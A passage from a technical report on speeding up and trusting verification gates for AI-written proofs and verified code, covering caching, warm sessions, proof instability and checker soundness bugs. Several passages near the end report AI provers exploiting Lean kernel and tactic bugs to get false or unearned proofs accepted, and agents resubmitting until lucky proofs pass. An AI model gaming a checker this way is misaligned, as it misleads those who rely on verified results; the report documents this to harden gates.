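| 100 | 257.6 s | 7.8 s | 33 | 25 |

LeanProbe is slower for a single candidate and about 7.5 times faster for ten. Counting the final check, it saves time from the third candidate on. If the gate also runs a strict checker such as Comparator, that check adds time in either case. The prepare step may add no noticeable wait if LeanProbe runs it while the model is writing its first candidate.

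In a second benchmark, Milikić and colleagues used files with five declarations each. They checked each declaration twice, once with `sorry` in place of part of the proof and once complete, for ten checks per file. LeanProbe took between 2.3 and 4.8 seconds for all ten. Ordinary Lean, rerun for each check on the file up to that point, took 9 to 14 times as long.

That factor mostly reflects the number of checks in the test. On Linux, LeanProbe's ten checks together took little longer than a single prepare step, and each run of ordinary Lean took about as long as a prepare step. Doing that step once instead of ten times gives a factor of about ten, and a longer file should give a larger one. Seven of the eight measurements lie between 9 and 12, and the figure of 14 is probably a fluke. It comes from one file on macOS, where checking the growing part took 68 seconds in total but checking the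 whole file every time took 40. Milikić and colleagues timed each file only once.

These candidates were also quick to check. A stored environment doesn't speed up the candidate's own tactics, so a proof that takes a minute to elaborate still takes a minute at every attempt. If the agent changes `helper`, LeanProbe has to prepare the environment again.

### Keeping the library loaded

A gate that receives unrelated proofs can load Mathlib in advance, even though it can't prepare for a particular theorem. Axiom Math's AXLE service does this, and so does Kimina Lean Server, which keeps a pool of Lean processes running. Xin and colleagues compared both systems with starting a fresh Lean process for every proof. They used the 5,000 competition proofs mentioned earlier and ran eight checks at a time on an eight-core machine.

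| | Fresh process | AXLE | Kimina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time | 5.14 s | 1.05 s | 0.75 s |
| Average time | 7.8 s | 3.8 s | 3.8 s |
| 90th percentile | 9.81 s | 5.96 s | 6.38 s |
| Verdicts per second | 1.03 | 2.09 | 2.13 |

The averages are calculated from the total running times, assuming that all eight places were always busy.

A fresh process is about four seconds slower than AXLE at the median, on average and at the 90th percentile. Preloading therefore seems to save about four seconds per check, whether the proof is easy or hard. This makes the median check about five times as fast with AXLE and seven times as fast with Kimina. Throughput only doubles, because slow proofs take up most of the total time, and saving four seconds on each makes little difference to them.

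All three set-ups returned the same verdict on every proof. Kimina's median is lower because it passes each request to a process that is already running, while AXLE gives every request its own sandboxed process. The sandbox prevents one candidate from changing definitions or settings that a later check would use, and a crash affects only the request that caused it. For a gate that checks AI-written files, this isolation is worth the extra 0.3 seconds.

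Xin and colleagues built AXLE, but they took some care to make the comparison with Kimina fair. They switched off extra bookkeeping that Kimina doesn't do and left out network delays for both systems.

Preloading works only when the imports are known in advance. AXLE's public service offers fixed sets of imports, usually just Mathlib, and doesn't accept projects with several files. Axiom Math can add a project as a custom environment, but has to build and register it beforehand. If an agent kept changing the lower layers of its project, the environment would soon be out of date.

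### Several candidates in one file

VERITAS has no warm session and instead batches its candidates into files like this one:

```
import Mathlib

private theorem attempt_0 ... := by
  -- steps that Lean has already accepted
  -- candidate 0

private theorem attempt_1 ... := by
  -- the same accepted steps
  -- candidate 1
```

VERITAS can check several candidates together because Lean's messages include line numbers, which let it match each error to a candidate. On 20 competition problems, this was 5.9 times faster than separate calls for six candidates and 15.3 times faster for 16.

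If loading takes time *L*, each candidate takes time *c*, and Lean checks the *K* candidates one after another, then

*speed-up = K(L + c) / (L + Kc)*

Both measurements fit this formula if *c* is about 0.3% of *L*, which means nearly all the time in a separate call went on start-up. The benefit shrinks quickly for slower candidates. If each took as long to check as Mathlib takes to load, a batch of six would be only 1.7 times faster.

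The verdicts in a batch also arrive together, so even if an attempt fails immediately, its verdict doesn't arrive until the slowest attempt finishes. If an attempt makes the batch exceed its 90-second time limit, VERITAS splits the batch and tries again. Each attempt contains its own copy of the accepted steps, so Lean repeats them every time. A checkpoint like those in Isabelle would avoid this repetition.

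Batching suits a model that writes several candidates before it needs a verdict. An agent that revises one attempt at a time has nothing to batch, so a warm session is the better choice.

### How much of the loop is checking?

The agent also has to wait for the model to write each revision. Here is an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose a model writes one candidate at a time, and a stored environment cuts the check from 2.6 seconds to 0.05:

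| Writing a revision | Loop before | Loop after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 7.6 s | 5.05 s | 34% |
| 30 s | 32.6 s | 30.05 s | 8% |
| 2 min | 122.6 s | 120.05 s | 2% |

The check is 52 times faster, but if writing takes 30 seconds, the whole loop is only 8% shorter.

Caching saves more time when the model makes parallel attempts. If it writes 16 candidates in the same 30 seconds and one worker checks them in turn, full checks add 42 seconds and cached checks add less than one. Caching therefore shortens the loop from about 72 seconds to 31, provided the prepare step runs while the model is writing. A gate could also shorten the wait by using 16 workers without a cache, but it would need the processors and memory to run them.

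Results from VERITAS allow an estimate of how much of a real system's time goes on start-up. With Claude Haiku 5.5, VERITAS spent an average of 187 seconds on each theorem that its first five samples had failed to prove. Its reported totals imply about six model calls and 11 Lean calls per theorem. If start-up took four seconds per Lean call, as in the comparison of AXLE with fresh processes, it would account for about 45 seconds, or a quarter of the time. With GPT-6 Luna, which took 299 seconds per theorem, the share would be about 15%. These estimates are rough because start-up times vary between machines, but they suggest that VERITAS could gain from a warm session even though it already batches its candidates.

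Two studies from October 2026 timed the checking done during training and reached opposite conclusions about how much it matters.

In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, a training step with Dafny took about an hour for the largest model. Updating the model took just over half of that time, and generating text took about a third. Everything else, including verification, took less than a sixth, and the study concludes that verification was not the bottleneck.

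An agent at a gate doesn't update its model after every batch of attempts. Without that update, verification and the rest of the scoring could take up to a third of the remaining time. The low share also depends partly on storing verdicts and overlapping verification with generation. The system also kept verifier processes running for Nagini, which made each call about ten times faster, but it restarted Dafny for each call.

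Checking took much longer in *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*. Each training step produced 1,024 Lean proofs, and 64 workers needed about 420 seconds to check them, 40% of the 1,050-second step. The workers already kept their libraries loaded and reused earlier compilation results, so most of the remaining time was spent checking the proofs themselves. Checking started only after the model had finished generating.

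To shorten the wait, the study cut the time limit per proof from 60 seconds to 13. This reduced checking to about 90 seconds per step, but the resulting model solved 59.8% of test problems at the first attempt instead of 62.4%. Even the 60-second limit rejected some correct proofs. When the researchers gave 870 timed-out proofs ten minutes each, Lean finished checking 797 and accepted 463.

They also trained models to predict Lean's verdict and used the predictions for proofs that Lean had not finished checking after 90 seconds. This made training steps 31% shorter and left the final success rate almost unchanged, at 62.2%. A gate couldn't rely on such predictions, because by the end of the run the predictor accepted 28.9% of the invalid proofs it was given.

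A predictor can still help decide what a gate checks first. From a set of undergraduate mathematics problems, the researchers took those with at least one valid candidate proof and checked only one candidate for each. The predictor's choice was valid for 57.2% of these problems, compared with 47.9% for a random choice. If Lean does the final check, a wrong prediction only causes delay.

### Do faster checks help an agent finish?

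Milikić and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 five proof projects from computer science, such as proving that an algorithm finds shortest paths. In one set of runs the agent could use LeanProbe, and in another it could run Lean only from the command line. It solved all five projects both ways. The table shows how many times it had to call the model:

| Project | With LeanProbe | Command line only |
|---|---|---|
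| Binary heap | 27 | 72 |
| Dijkstra's algorithm (shortest paths) | 20 | 29 |
| Segment tree | 85 | 73 |
| Treap | 144 | 188 |
| Kruskal's algorithm (spanning trees) | 37 | 53 |
| Total | 313 | 415 |

With LeanProbe, the agent needed 25% fewer calls in total. But a call counts the same whether the check before it took a hundredth of a second or an hour, so this comparison doesn't directly measure how much a faster verdict helps. The agent may have needed fewer calls because LeanProbe's error messages were clearer, or because quick checks led it to test smaller changes. Each project also had only one run of each kind, and the binary heap alone accounts for 45 of the 102 calls saved.

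Milikić and colleagues also had agents turn two mathematics papers into complete Lean projects, with a limit of 2,000 model calls. They varied two components: a queue that gives the agent one theorem at a time and records its failed attempts, and a set of Lean tools that includes LeanProbe, library search and access to open goals.

| Paper and model | Queue and tools | Queue only | Tools only | Neither |
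|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythagorean triples, Kimi-K2.6 | 1,043 | 1,561 | failed | failed |
| Cramér–Wold theorem, Kimi-K2.6 | 1,278 | failed | failed | failed |
| Pythagorean triples, GPT-5.5 | 258 | 277 | 568 | 984 |
| Cramér–Wold theorem, GPT-5.5 | 495 | 959 | 448 | 476 |

With Kimi-K2.6, the weaker model in these tests, whether the agent finished depended on the queue. The tools reduced the number of calls in every comparison where both runs succeeded, although sometimes only slightly. LeanProbe's share of the reduction is unknown because the agent received all the tools together. The paper reports no running times for these projects, and each figure again comes from a single run.

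If an agent checks its work after each of 1,000 model calls, saving 2.5 seconds per check would save about 42 minutes in total. At 30 seconds per call, the calls themselves would take more than eight hours. By this estimate, halving the number of calls would save far more time than making every check instant.

Fast checks can reduce the number of calls to the model if the system uses them to try proof steps without it. When Lean rejects a proof, VERITAS replaces the failing step with a fixed list of standard tactics and checks again. By repairing its first five samples this way, and trying the same kind of tactics on the goals they left open, it proved ten more theorems with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 17 more with GPT-6 Luna before it called the model again. With this automation switched off, VERITAS made 40% fewer Lean calls with Claude and 33% fewer with GPT-6 Luna. It solved only one theorem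 fewer with each model, but the model fees for the search rose 22% with GPT-6 Luna and hardly changed with Claude.

An agent can also keep the good parts of a failed proof. In a demonstration by Xin and colleagues, a model's proof about greatest common divisors failed to compile. AXLE turned the proof's two intermediate claims into separate lemmas. The model proved one, a fixed repair procedure proved the other, and AXLE merged the results with the original argument. The whole proof took two model calls.

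### Proofs that take minutes or hours

Saving a few seconds of start-up makes little difference when the proof is slow. *Reviving DSP for Advanced Theorem Proving in the Era of Reasoning Models* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which language models write only the outline of a proof. Lean then searches for the missing steps, with suggestions from another model. The search and checking may take up to 40 minutes. Starting Lean five seconds faster would save 0.2% of a 40-minute run.

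Reusing part of the proof can still help a great deal. Suppose a revision takes 30 seconds to write and ten minutes to check. If the checker can reuse most of its earlier work and finish in one minute, each round of writing and checking falls from 630 seconds to 90, so the agent can make seven times as many attempts per hour. The potential savings from warm sessions and smaller files were even larger for the liblzma proofs, where checking a single file could take hours.

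Accounts of agents working with SMT-based verifiers give less detail about waiting. According to F*'s *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, agents have written a verified garbage collector for the language OCaml and a verified implementation of TLS 1.3, the protocol that secures web connections. Each has more than 100,000 lines of code and proof. The page gives no checking times. Its main advice is for people to think carefully about a system's abstractions, so that agents can prove things about the system and people can understand the result. Good abstractions should also shorten the wait by making contracts change less often.

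The Dafny agents in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* had 20 turns per problem. Some mid-sized models wrote correct loop invariants but ran out of turns before completing the proof. A faster verifier would not have helped them, because the limit was on turns. Under a time limit, each second saved on a check would have left more time for another attempt.

The same study tested its largest model on Verus programs, which the model had not seen in training. The model produced a verified program for only 36.6% of the code-generation problems. An agent with that success rate would spend much of its checking time waiting for rejections.

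## Which changes defeat reuse?

Reuse saves little when a revision changes something that many verdicts depend on, or when the changed code is slow to prove.

A program has 400 functions, and a solver needs 3 seconds for each. The gate takes 5 seconds to start and then runs 16 solvers at once. A full check takes 25 rounds of 3 seconds plus start-up, or 80 seconds. With a per-function cache, most waits are much shorter:

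| Edit | Share of edits | Functions to recheck | Rounds | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the body of one function | 80% | 1 | 1 | 8 s |
| a contract with ten callers | 15% | 11 | 1 | 8 s |
| a definition that 300 functions use | 5% | 300 | 19 | 62 s |

The median wait is 8 seconds, a tenth of the time a full check takes. The mean is 0.95 × 8 + 0.05 × 62 = 10.7 seconds, and the 5% of edits that change the shared definition account for 29% of the total waiting time. If each revision independently has a 5% chance of changing that definition, an agent that makes 20 revisions has a 64% chance of at least one 62-second wait.

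Keeping the solvers running between checks would remove the start-up time and cut the mean to 5.7 seconds. Edits to the shared definition would account for half of that new mean, because large edits make up a larger share of the total as a gate gets faster at small ones.

### Changed definitions and statements

In the example, the contract edit takes no longer than the body edit because 16 solvers can check a function and its ten callers in one round. With 100 callers, the wait would be 26 seconds. Changing a shared definition, such as `Sorted` in the sorting program, is usually worse because it appears in many contracts. In Mathlib, even adding a public theorem triggers rebuilds downstream.

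A changed definition can also break existing proofs, even if the program behaves exactly as before. The Lean proof below is an illustration:

```
def lastDigit (n : Nat) : Nat := n % 10

theorem lastDigit_lt (n : Nat) : lastDigit n < 10 := by
  unfold lastDigit     -- the goal becomes n % 10 < 10
  omega
```

Suppose the author moves the calculation into a helper function:

```
private def helper (n : Nat) : Nat := n % 10
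def lastDigit (n : Nat) : Nat := helper n
```

The goal after `unfold lastDigit` is now `helper n < 10`. The arithmetic procedure `omega` does not unfold `helper`, so the proof fails. Changing the first step to `unfold lastDigit helper` repairs it.

Mandiga and Li (2026), in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, measured how often this happens. They made 458 such changes to small Lean programs, proved in Lean that each new version was equivalent to the old one, and then ran the old correctness proofs unchanged. After they moved code into a helper, only 4.3% of the human-written reference proofs still worked, as did between 13.3% and 26.8% of the proofs by three specialised AI provers. Giving the function's result a local name broke no proofs.

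Changing a single identifier repaired 51 of the 54 broken reference proofs that Mandiga and Li tried to fix this way, and 58 of 85 broken AI proofs. But at a gate, each broken proof can mean a rejection, another call to the model and another check. An agent's tools could avoid that extra round by trying simple repairs before submitting the proof. The reference proofs covered only the simpler programs, most of them a single line long, so these rates may not hold for larger ones.

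### How local are AI-written changes?

On GitHub, AI agents change about as much code per pull request (a proposed set of changes) as people do. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) compared more than 31,000 pull requests by agents, from December 2024 to July 2025, with about 6,000 by people. The median was 90 lines and three files for agents, and 88 lines and four files for people. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) also found that people's changes touched more files, and called the difference medium-sized. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found a negligible difference in the same direction.

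However, agents' code may need rechecking more often. In Pham and Ghaleb's data, later pull requests modified 14% of the files that agents had added, half of them within a day. They modified 3% of the files that people had added, and half of those modifications came more than three weeks later. Agents' new functions and classes also disappeared sooner, and removing a function forces a recheck of everything that called it.

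Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers*, looked for changes to Python code that could break its callers, such as a renamed function or a new parameter list:

| | AI agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| pull requests with such a change | 11.3% | 21.2% |
| changed files with such a change | 3.5% | 7.4% |
| – when fixing bugs | 2.7% | 5.3% |
| – when refactoring | 6.7% | 4.4% |
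| – during routine maintenance | 9.4% | 5.0% |

The Python figures probably understate how often edits to verified code change a contract or a shared definition. A contract can change while the function's name and parameters stay the same, and a study of Python signatures would miss that. A pull request also usually contains the finished result of many revisions and may leave out the abandoned ones. The 20% rate in the invented example may therefore be less pessimistic than it looks next to these figures.

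Some models also change much more than they need to. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) planted small bugs in 400 short Python functions, so they knew the smallest possible fix, which never touched more than two lines. One bug could be fixed by changing a single line, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including input checks that no test required. Among the models that fixed this bug on all five attempts, the median number of added lines ranged from 2 to 60.

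Over-editing a function adds verification work even with a per-function cache, which rechecks the whole function after any edit. An extra 60 lines bring new proof obligations, and new loops need new invariants. The extra edits also leave less for a finer cache like Boogie's to reuse.

Over-editing defeats more reuse when it spreads to neighbouring functions. *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026) reports that models usually rewrite all the code even for a minor edit. A cache that hashes each function separately can still reuse its results for the functions that come out identical. But if the model also renames variables or tidies the code, every function it changes needs a new check. In the example, a rewritten file of 50 functions takes four rounds, so the author waits 17 seconds instead of 8. Lean's reuse within a file suffers more, because changing a single word near the top is enough to undo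 it.

### Proof instability

Some of these rechecks fail although nothing is wrong. An SMT proof that took two seconds yesterday may time out today because someone renamed a variable. Researchers call this *proof instability*. It occurs because a solver makes many arbitrary choices during its search, and details such as names and the order of definitions can influence them. A cache can't prevent this instability, because the edited obligation no longer matches its stored result.

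*Mariposa* (Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues, 2023) developed the standard way to measure instability. The study took 17,043 queries from six verified projects, written mostly in Dafny and F*, and made variants of each query by reordering its assertions, renaming its symbols or changing the solver's random seed. None of these changes affects whether a query is provable. The study ran 60 variants of each kind with a 60-second limit and called a query unstable if the solver proved some variants but not others, allowing for chance and for queries close to the time limit. With the newest version of Z3 at the time, 2.6% of the queries were unstable, and 5.0% in the worst project. Longer time limits helped only a little.

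*Cazamariposas*, a newer study by Zhou, Shah and colleagues, found less instability in Verus, where about 1% of 7,584 queries from ten projects were unstable. Of the failed Verus variants examined, about 43% returned "unknown" within a second and almost all the others ran until the 10-second limit, so a spurious rejection often takes as long as the gate allows.

A stored verdict hides instability. This is mostly an advantage, because the old proof is still valid and the author avoids a pointless rejection. But the gate may also store proofs that the solver found only by luck. An agent that resubmits until something passes will tend to accumulate such proofs, which stay in the cache until an edit or an upgrade forces a recheck.

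In the invented example, an instability rate of 2.6% means that about 8 of the 300 functions that use the shared definition have unstable proofs. If each of these passes nine times out of ten, all eight pass only 43% of the time, so more than half of correct edits to that definition would fail at first. The failures would be in functions that the agent had not touched, and it could waste many revisions looking for a mistake there. For an edit to one function body, the chance of a spurious failure is only about 0.3%.

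In *Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification*, Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues attribute 78% of the instability in existing query sets to irrelevant background facts. Their tool Shake filters out such facts, which reduced instability by 29% with Z3 and 41% with the solver cvc5. Proof localization also removes irrelevant facts, but it needs an earlier successful proof.

Cazamariposas instead repairs queries that are already unstable. It compares a variant that the solver proved with one it did not, and looks for background facts that the solver used too much or too little. In one Verus lemma, an unrelated function from a different library caused the instability. Cazamariposas repaired 70% of 615 unstable queries, and 61% needed only one change. People or agents still have to make the corresponding change in the source code.

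Another approach rewrites each query into a standard form so that renaming and reordering make no difference. *Towards SMT Solver Stability via Input Normalization* (Amrollahi, Preiner and colleagues, 2024) reports less variation in running time. But according to the Cazamariposas paper's summary of those results on the Mariposa queries, instability fell by 20% in one project, rose by 76% in another and rose by 4% overall. A standard form might be more useful as a cache key, because a renamed query would then match its stored result and the solver would not have to run.

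Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues, in *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability*, suggested that instability often comes from engineering problems that developers can fix. They have since found and fixed one in Z3, which they describe in *A Deeper Look at Depth* (2026). It concerns the limit that stops a solver from applying general rules forever. Here is a slightly simplified version of their example:

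```
rule 1, cost 1:   f(x+1) > f(x)
rule 2, cost 3:   f(f(x)) > f(x+2) > f(x)
facts:            f(0) > 0   and   f(3) < 0
limit:            total cost 3
```

The facts contradict the rules, since applying rule 1 three times gives `f(3) > f(2) > f(1) > f(0) > 0`. The total cost is 3, which is just within the limit. But if the solver applies rule 2 to `f(0)` first, it reaches `f(2)` at a cost of 3. The step to `f(3)` would then exceed the limit, so the solver stops and returns "unknown". Renaming can change the order of the steps, and therefore the result. Z3 now records the lowest-cost way it has found to reach each expression.

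Cebeci and colleagues tested the change on 55 particularly difficult queries with 100 versions each. The number of "unknown" answers fell from 489 to 29, and the number of queries with some versions proved and others "unknown" fell from 27 to 4. Timeouts barely fell, from 1,813 to 1,779. The change has been part of Z3 since version 5.0, so upgrading a gate's copy of Z3 should reduce quick spurious failures but leave about as many slow ones.

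A gate can take advantage of this variation by trying several variants of a slow query at once. If a solver proves half the variants, trying three succeeds 87.5% of the time, provided the outcomes are independent. A proof of one variant is a proof of all, because they all mean the same thing. Reordering could also make some queries much faster. Evans and colleagues studied queries from other kinds of tools and found one that took nearly 16 minutes in its original order and almost no time in the best order. They estimate that better ordering could cut Z3's time on hard model-checking queries by up to 38% on average.

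### Upgrades

A gate has to check everything again after an upgrade of the solver, the library or the proof assistant. This takes 80 seconds in the invented example and would take hours for Philipp's collection of security software. But upgrades are rare compared with an agent's revisions, and a gate can run the new version in the background and fill the cache before it switches, so the wait need not be a serious problem.

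Proofs that stop working are harder to deal with. In the Mariposa study, 285 queries were stable with Z3 4.8.5 but unstable with version 4.8.8, which came out about a year later. Zhou and colleagues searched the 1,453 code changes between the two versions for the ones responsible. Two changes, which together added only 26 lines, accounted for two thirds of the affected queries. Both altered how Z3 orders the alternatives in a formula. Z3's developers independently found the same two changes and fixed the problem.

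Many projects avoid the risk of a solver upgrade by staying with an old version. In 2023, F* still used a version of Z3 that was about four years old. This keeps the cache valid, but the project misses bug fixes and improvements such as the one in Z3 5.0. If an upgrade corrects an error that let false results through, the gate has to discard the old verdicts anyway.

Moving to a different solver is harder still. In *Sundance*, Shah, Jones and colleagues (2026) ran other solvers on 4,086 Verus queries from projects already verified with Z3, with a limit of 60 seconds. cvc5 proved 95.3% and Alt-Ergo 82.8%. Even with cvc5, a project of that size would have nearly 200 proofs to repair. These proofs fail partly because developers adjust their code until it works with Z3.

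In an AI-written project, an upgrade could be a good job for the agents, since some can repair the failed proofs in a separate copy while others keep using the old version and its cache.

### The slowest obligation

No cache helps when the edited function is itself the slow one, as in session 7 of the Dafny recordings. More solvers don't help either, unless the work can be split. For any revision,

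*wait ≥ start-up + max(longest single proof, total proof time / number of solvers)*

The cache reduces the total proof time, but it can reduce the longest proof only if that proof is not among those to recheck.

Suppose one of the 400 functions takes 40 seconds to verify instead of 3. Re-verification still takes 8 seconds after an edit to any other body, but it takes 45 seconds after an edit to the slow function. A full check takes 83 seconds if the gate starts with the slow function, so reuse makes checking this edit only 1.8 times faster. If the gate starts the slow function last, the full check takes 117 seconds, because 15 solvers are idle while the last one finishes. A gate should therefore record how long each proof took and start the slowest first.

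If half of an agent's revisions change the 40-second function and the rest follow the original pattern, the mean wait rises from 11 to 28 seconds. The median is no longer useful, because half the waits are 45 seconds and nearly all the others are 8.

A failed proof can also be the slowest one. If the gate allows 60 seconds per function and one proof times out, the complete result takes at least that long, even if everything else comes from the cache. An agent stuck on a hard function may face that wait repeatedly. A shorter limit during development would give it faster feedback, and the gate could use the full limit for the final check.

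### Making revisions cheaper

An agent can probably shorten the wait by editing shared definitions less often. It can settle the main definitions and contracts before writing most of the proofs, and combine several interface changes into one submission. In the example, re-verification would take 186 seconds for three separate edits to the shared definition, but takes 62 for a single combined edit.

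Hiding definitions reduces the number of proofs that depend on them. In Dafny, an author can mark a function `opaque`, so that a proof can use its body only after an explicit `reveal`. If the body changes, a cache that tracks reveals can keep the verdicts of all proofs that never reveal the function. Dafny's documentation recommends hiding information because solvers work best with just the facts they need, so hiding definitions can also make proofs more stable.

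Slow functions are worth splitting. If the 40-second function becomes four 10-second functions, re-verification takes 15 seconds whether an edit affects one of them or all four. But if a single assertion accounts for 38 of the 40 seconds, splitting off the rest saves only 2 seconds, and the author has to break that assertion into smaller steps. Dafny's `{:split_here}` attribute divides a function's assertions into batches that different solvers can check at the same time, without changing the program.

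It also helps to look for unstable proofs before an upgrade or a changed definition exposes them. Dafny's `measure-complexity` command repeats each proof with different random seeds and reports its resource use. Random seeds alone miss some unstable proofs, but the command also changes names and ordering. The documentation recommends keeping the standard deviation of resource use below 20% of the mean, and a companion tool can fail the build if a proof exceeds that limit. In the invented example, an edit to one body leaves 15 of the 16 solvers idle, so ten repetitions would usually fit into the same 3 seconds.

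*LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) describes a ten-step process in which Claude Code writes programs and proofs and uses solver measurements as feedback. It also warns that proving each obligation separately is not enough, because the complete program has to verify with Dafny's normal settings.

Models make smaller edits when asked to keep as much of the original code as possible. When Zhu and colleagues added this request, unnecessary edits fell on average from 19.5% to 13.1% of the function's code tokens, and the share of bugs fixed rose by 2.3 percentage points. The models that had over-edited the most also improved the most. All the models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones did not consistently over-edit less than those they replaced.

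The output format can also help. *To Diff or Not to Diff?* trained models to choose between rewriting all the code and replacing only complete logical blocks. They were as accurate as models that always rewrote everything, and on long code they cut both the time and cost of generating it by more than 30%. Blocks also match the units that a per-function cache stores, so any block the model doesn't rewrite keeps its verdict.

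A tool can enforce limits on a model's edits when instructions aren't enough. *DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) lets a model add proof annotations to a Dafny program but rejects any change to the program's logic. It also removes invariants that the proof doesn't need, which leaves less to recheck next time. With Claude Sonnet 3.5, it proved 86% of a standard set of programs, 16 percentage points more than the model alone, although part of the gain came from a library of proof hints.

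Developers can also train models to make small edits. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on examples of minimal fixes, it learned to handle only the kinds of bug it had seen. A model trained with reinforcement learning could also handle new kinds. It fixed 78% of those bugs, and the unnecessary part of its edits averaged 5%.

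## Can a verdict assembled from stored results be trusted?

A gate that checks everything from source relies on its checker and on the formal statement. A gate that reuses results also relies on four other things:

- It has recorded every dependency.
- The stored files are what an honest check produced.
- A warm session carries nothing over from earlier candidates.
- The checker that gave the old verdicts had no bug that let false results through.

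Ding and Shang list the first among the conditions of their soundness theorem and implicitly assume the other three. Each of the four has failed in practice or come close to failing.

A verdict can depend on software outside the checker. Lean 4.34 no longer builds against versions of GMP, a library for arithmetic on large numbers, older than 6.3.0. According to The Lean Language Reference, bugs in those versions can make Lean produce unsound results in rare cases. Verdicts from two machines with the same version of Lean could therefore differ in reliability, and a cache key that recorded only Lean's version would let one machine reuse the other's verdicts.

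**Stored files** can be damaged. Before the same release, a full disk could silently truncate an `.olean` file, and a failed transfer could leave a corrupted file in Lake's cache. A hash of the contents catches such accidents, but it can't show that the file came from a genuine check. Lean code can perform arbitrary actions while Lean is checking it, so a gate should not let a submission write to the cache that other submissions use. Comparator, the strictest of the Lean checkers described earlier, builds a submission in a sandbox, exports the finished proof and checks it outside the sandbox, which makes its verdict much safer to store.

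**Carry-over** affected Lean's own kernel until September. The kernel often checks whether two expressions are equal by definition, and it stored its positive results in groups. If it had found *a* equal to *b* and *b* equal to *c*, it treated *a* and *c* as equal too, even where its direct test would not have confirmed this. Its result could therefore depend on earlier comparisons. An AI agent at OpenAI used this flaw to build two different false proofs. The kernel now stores each pair separately, so earlier comparisons no longer affect the result.

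That happened within a single check, but a session that serves many candidates has more chances to fail in the same way. AXLE avoids this risk by giving each request its own process. Ren and Li say their Isabelle service's isolation uses fewer resources but is weaker, because one client's candidates share a process. In their checkpoint tests, they rechecked each piece of theory after returning to a checkpoint, and the report matched the first one in all 1,000 repetitions.

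### When the old checker had a bug

A soundness bug lets a checker accept a proof of something false. Lean 4.33, released in August 2026, fixed four such bugs in the kernel and one in the module system, along with a possible sixth. The Lean Language Reference notes that two of the five also affected Comparator, unless the user added an independent checker.

One of those two had already let an invalid proof through. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. According to the developers' account, which the forum user skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the bug to a short proof of a contradiction three days later, and the developers had a fix within an hour of that report.

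Upgrading the kernel doesn't correct the verdicts already stored. Suppose a kernel bug led a gate to accept a false lemma in July and store the verdict. In August the gate installs the repaired kernel, and an agent submits a theorem that follows from the lemma. If the gate reuses the old verdict, the new kernel checks only the step from the lemma to the theorem. That step is valid, so the gate accepts the theorem. A false lemma can lead to a contradiction, and any theorem follows from a contradiction, so one bad cache entry could support any number of false results.

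A cache key that includes the checker's version prevents this for anything submitted again. The gate also has to recheck earlier accepted work that isn't resubmitted. For Lean this can be quick if the gate has kept the proofs in exported form, because it can run the kernel without the tactics. As a rough guide, de Moura's figure for all of Mathlib is about 100 seconds. An SMT-based gate usually has no proof to replay, so it has to repeat the solver's search.

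Such rechecks may be needed often, since Lean had five releases with kernel fixes in 54 days in the summer of 2026. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026) describes the first, which came after Patrick Hulin found a bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) describes the fix for the bug behind the Collatz proof. Lean 4.33 came next, followed by a patch with more kernel fixes, described in The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* (2026). Lean 4.34 then closed three more routes to a contradiction, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found with the company's internal models.

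A second kernel helps if it has different bugs. The Collatz proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust, because of an unrelated bug that nanoda's developer had just fixed. Another checker, lean4lean, shared the official kernel's bug because part of lean4lean is a port of the official code. Anyone running a gate that relies on several kernels therefore has to keep all of them up to date, and should not treat them as fully independent.

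Nearly all these bugs need a deliberately constructed input, so the old verdicts on a library written in good faith by people are probably fine. This is less clear for AI-written proofs, because training rewards a prover for whatever the checker accepts, and the prover may learn to exploit a bug without being told about it. An older bug, in versions of Lean before 4.20, let a search tactic report success without a theorem that had passed the kernel in the ordinary way. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) found that at least three of the benchmark solutions claimed for the AI prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on it.

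The bug can also be in the gate's own scripts. In *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026), a study of AI provers that make repeated attempts, the script that screened Lean's output missed one form of the warning that a proof uses `sorry`, so it wrongly reported success and eleven runs stopped. The researchers corrected the script, marked the wrongly accepted attempts as failures and resumed the runs. They could do this because they had kept the attempts and Lean's messages as well as the verdicts.

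### What stricter checks cost

Xin and colleagues' comparison of strict checkers shows how much trusting less slows verification. They ran each tool on 1,000 requests from AXLE's real traffic, four at a time on a 16-core machine.

| | AXLE's check | SafeVerify | Comparator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time | 0.97 s | 10.1 s | 95.7 s |
| Average time | 9.2 s | 37.3 s | 151.3 s |
| Verdicts per minute | 26 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
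| No verdict within 10 minutes | 0 | 1 | 62 |

The averages are the total running times divided by 1,000. At the median, AXLE's check is 99 times as fast as Comparator, but on average it is only 16 times as fast, again because of slow proofs.

Both slower tools pass every declaration through the kernel again, reload the imports for each request, and take further precautions such as sandboxing.

Comparator reached a verdict on 938 requests, and AXLE's fast check agreed every time. But 880 of those verdicts were rejections, so only the other 58 could have exposed a false proof that the fast check had let through. With no errors in 58 cases, the error rate could still be as high as about 5%, at 95% confidence. For the 880 rejections, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 0.3%.

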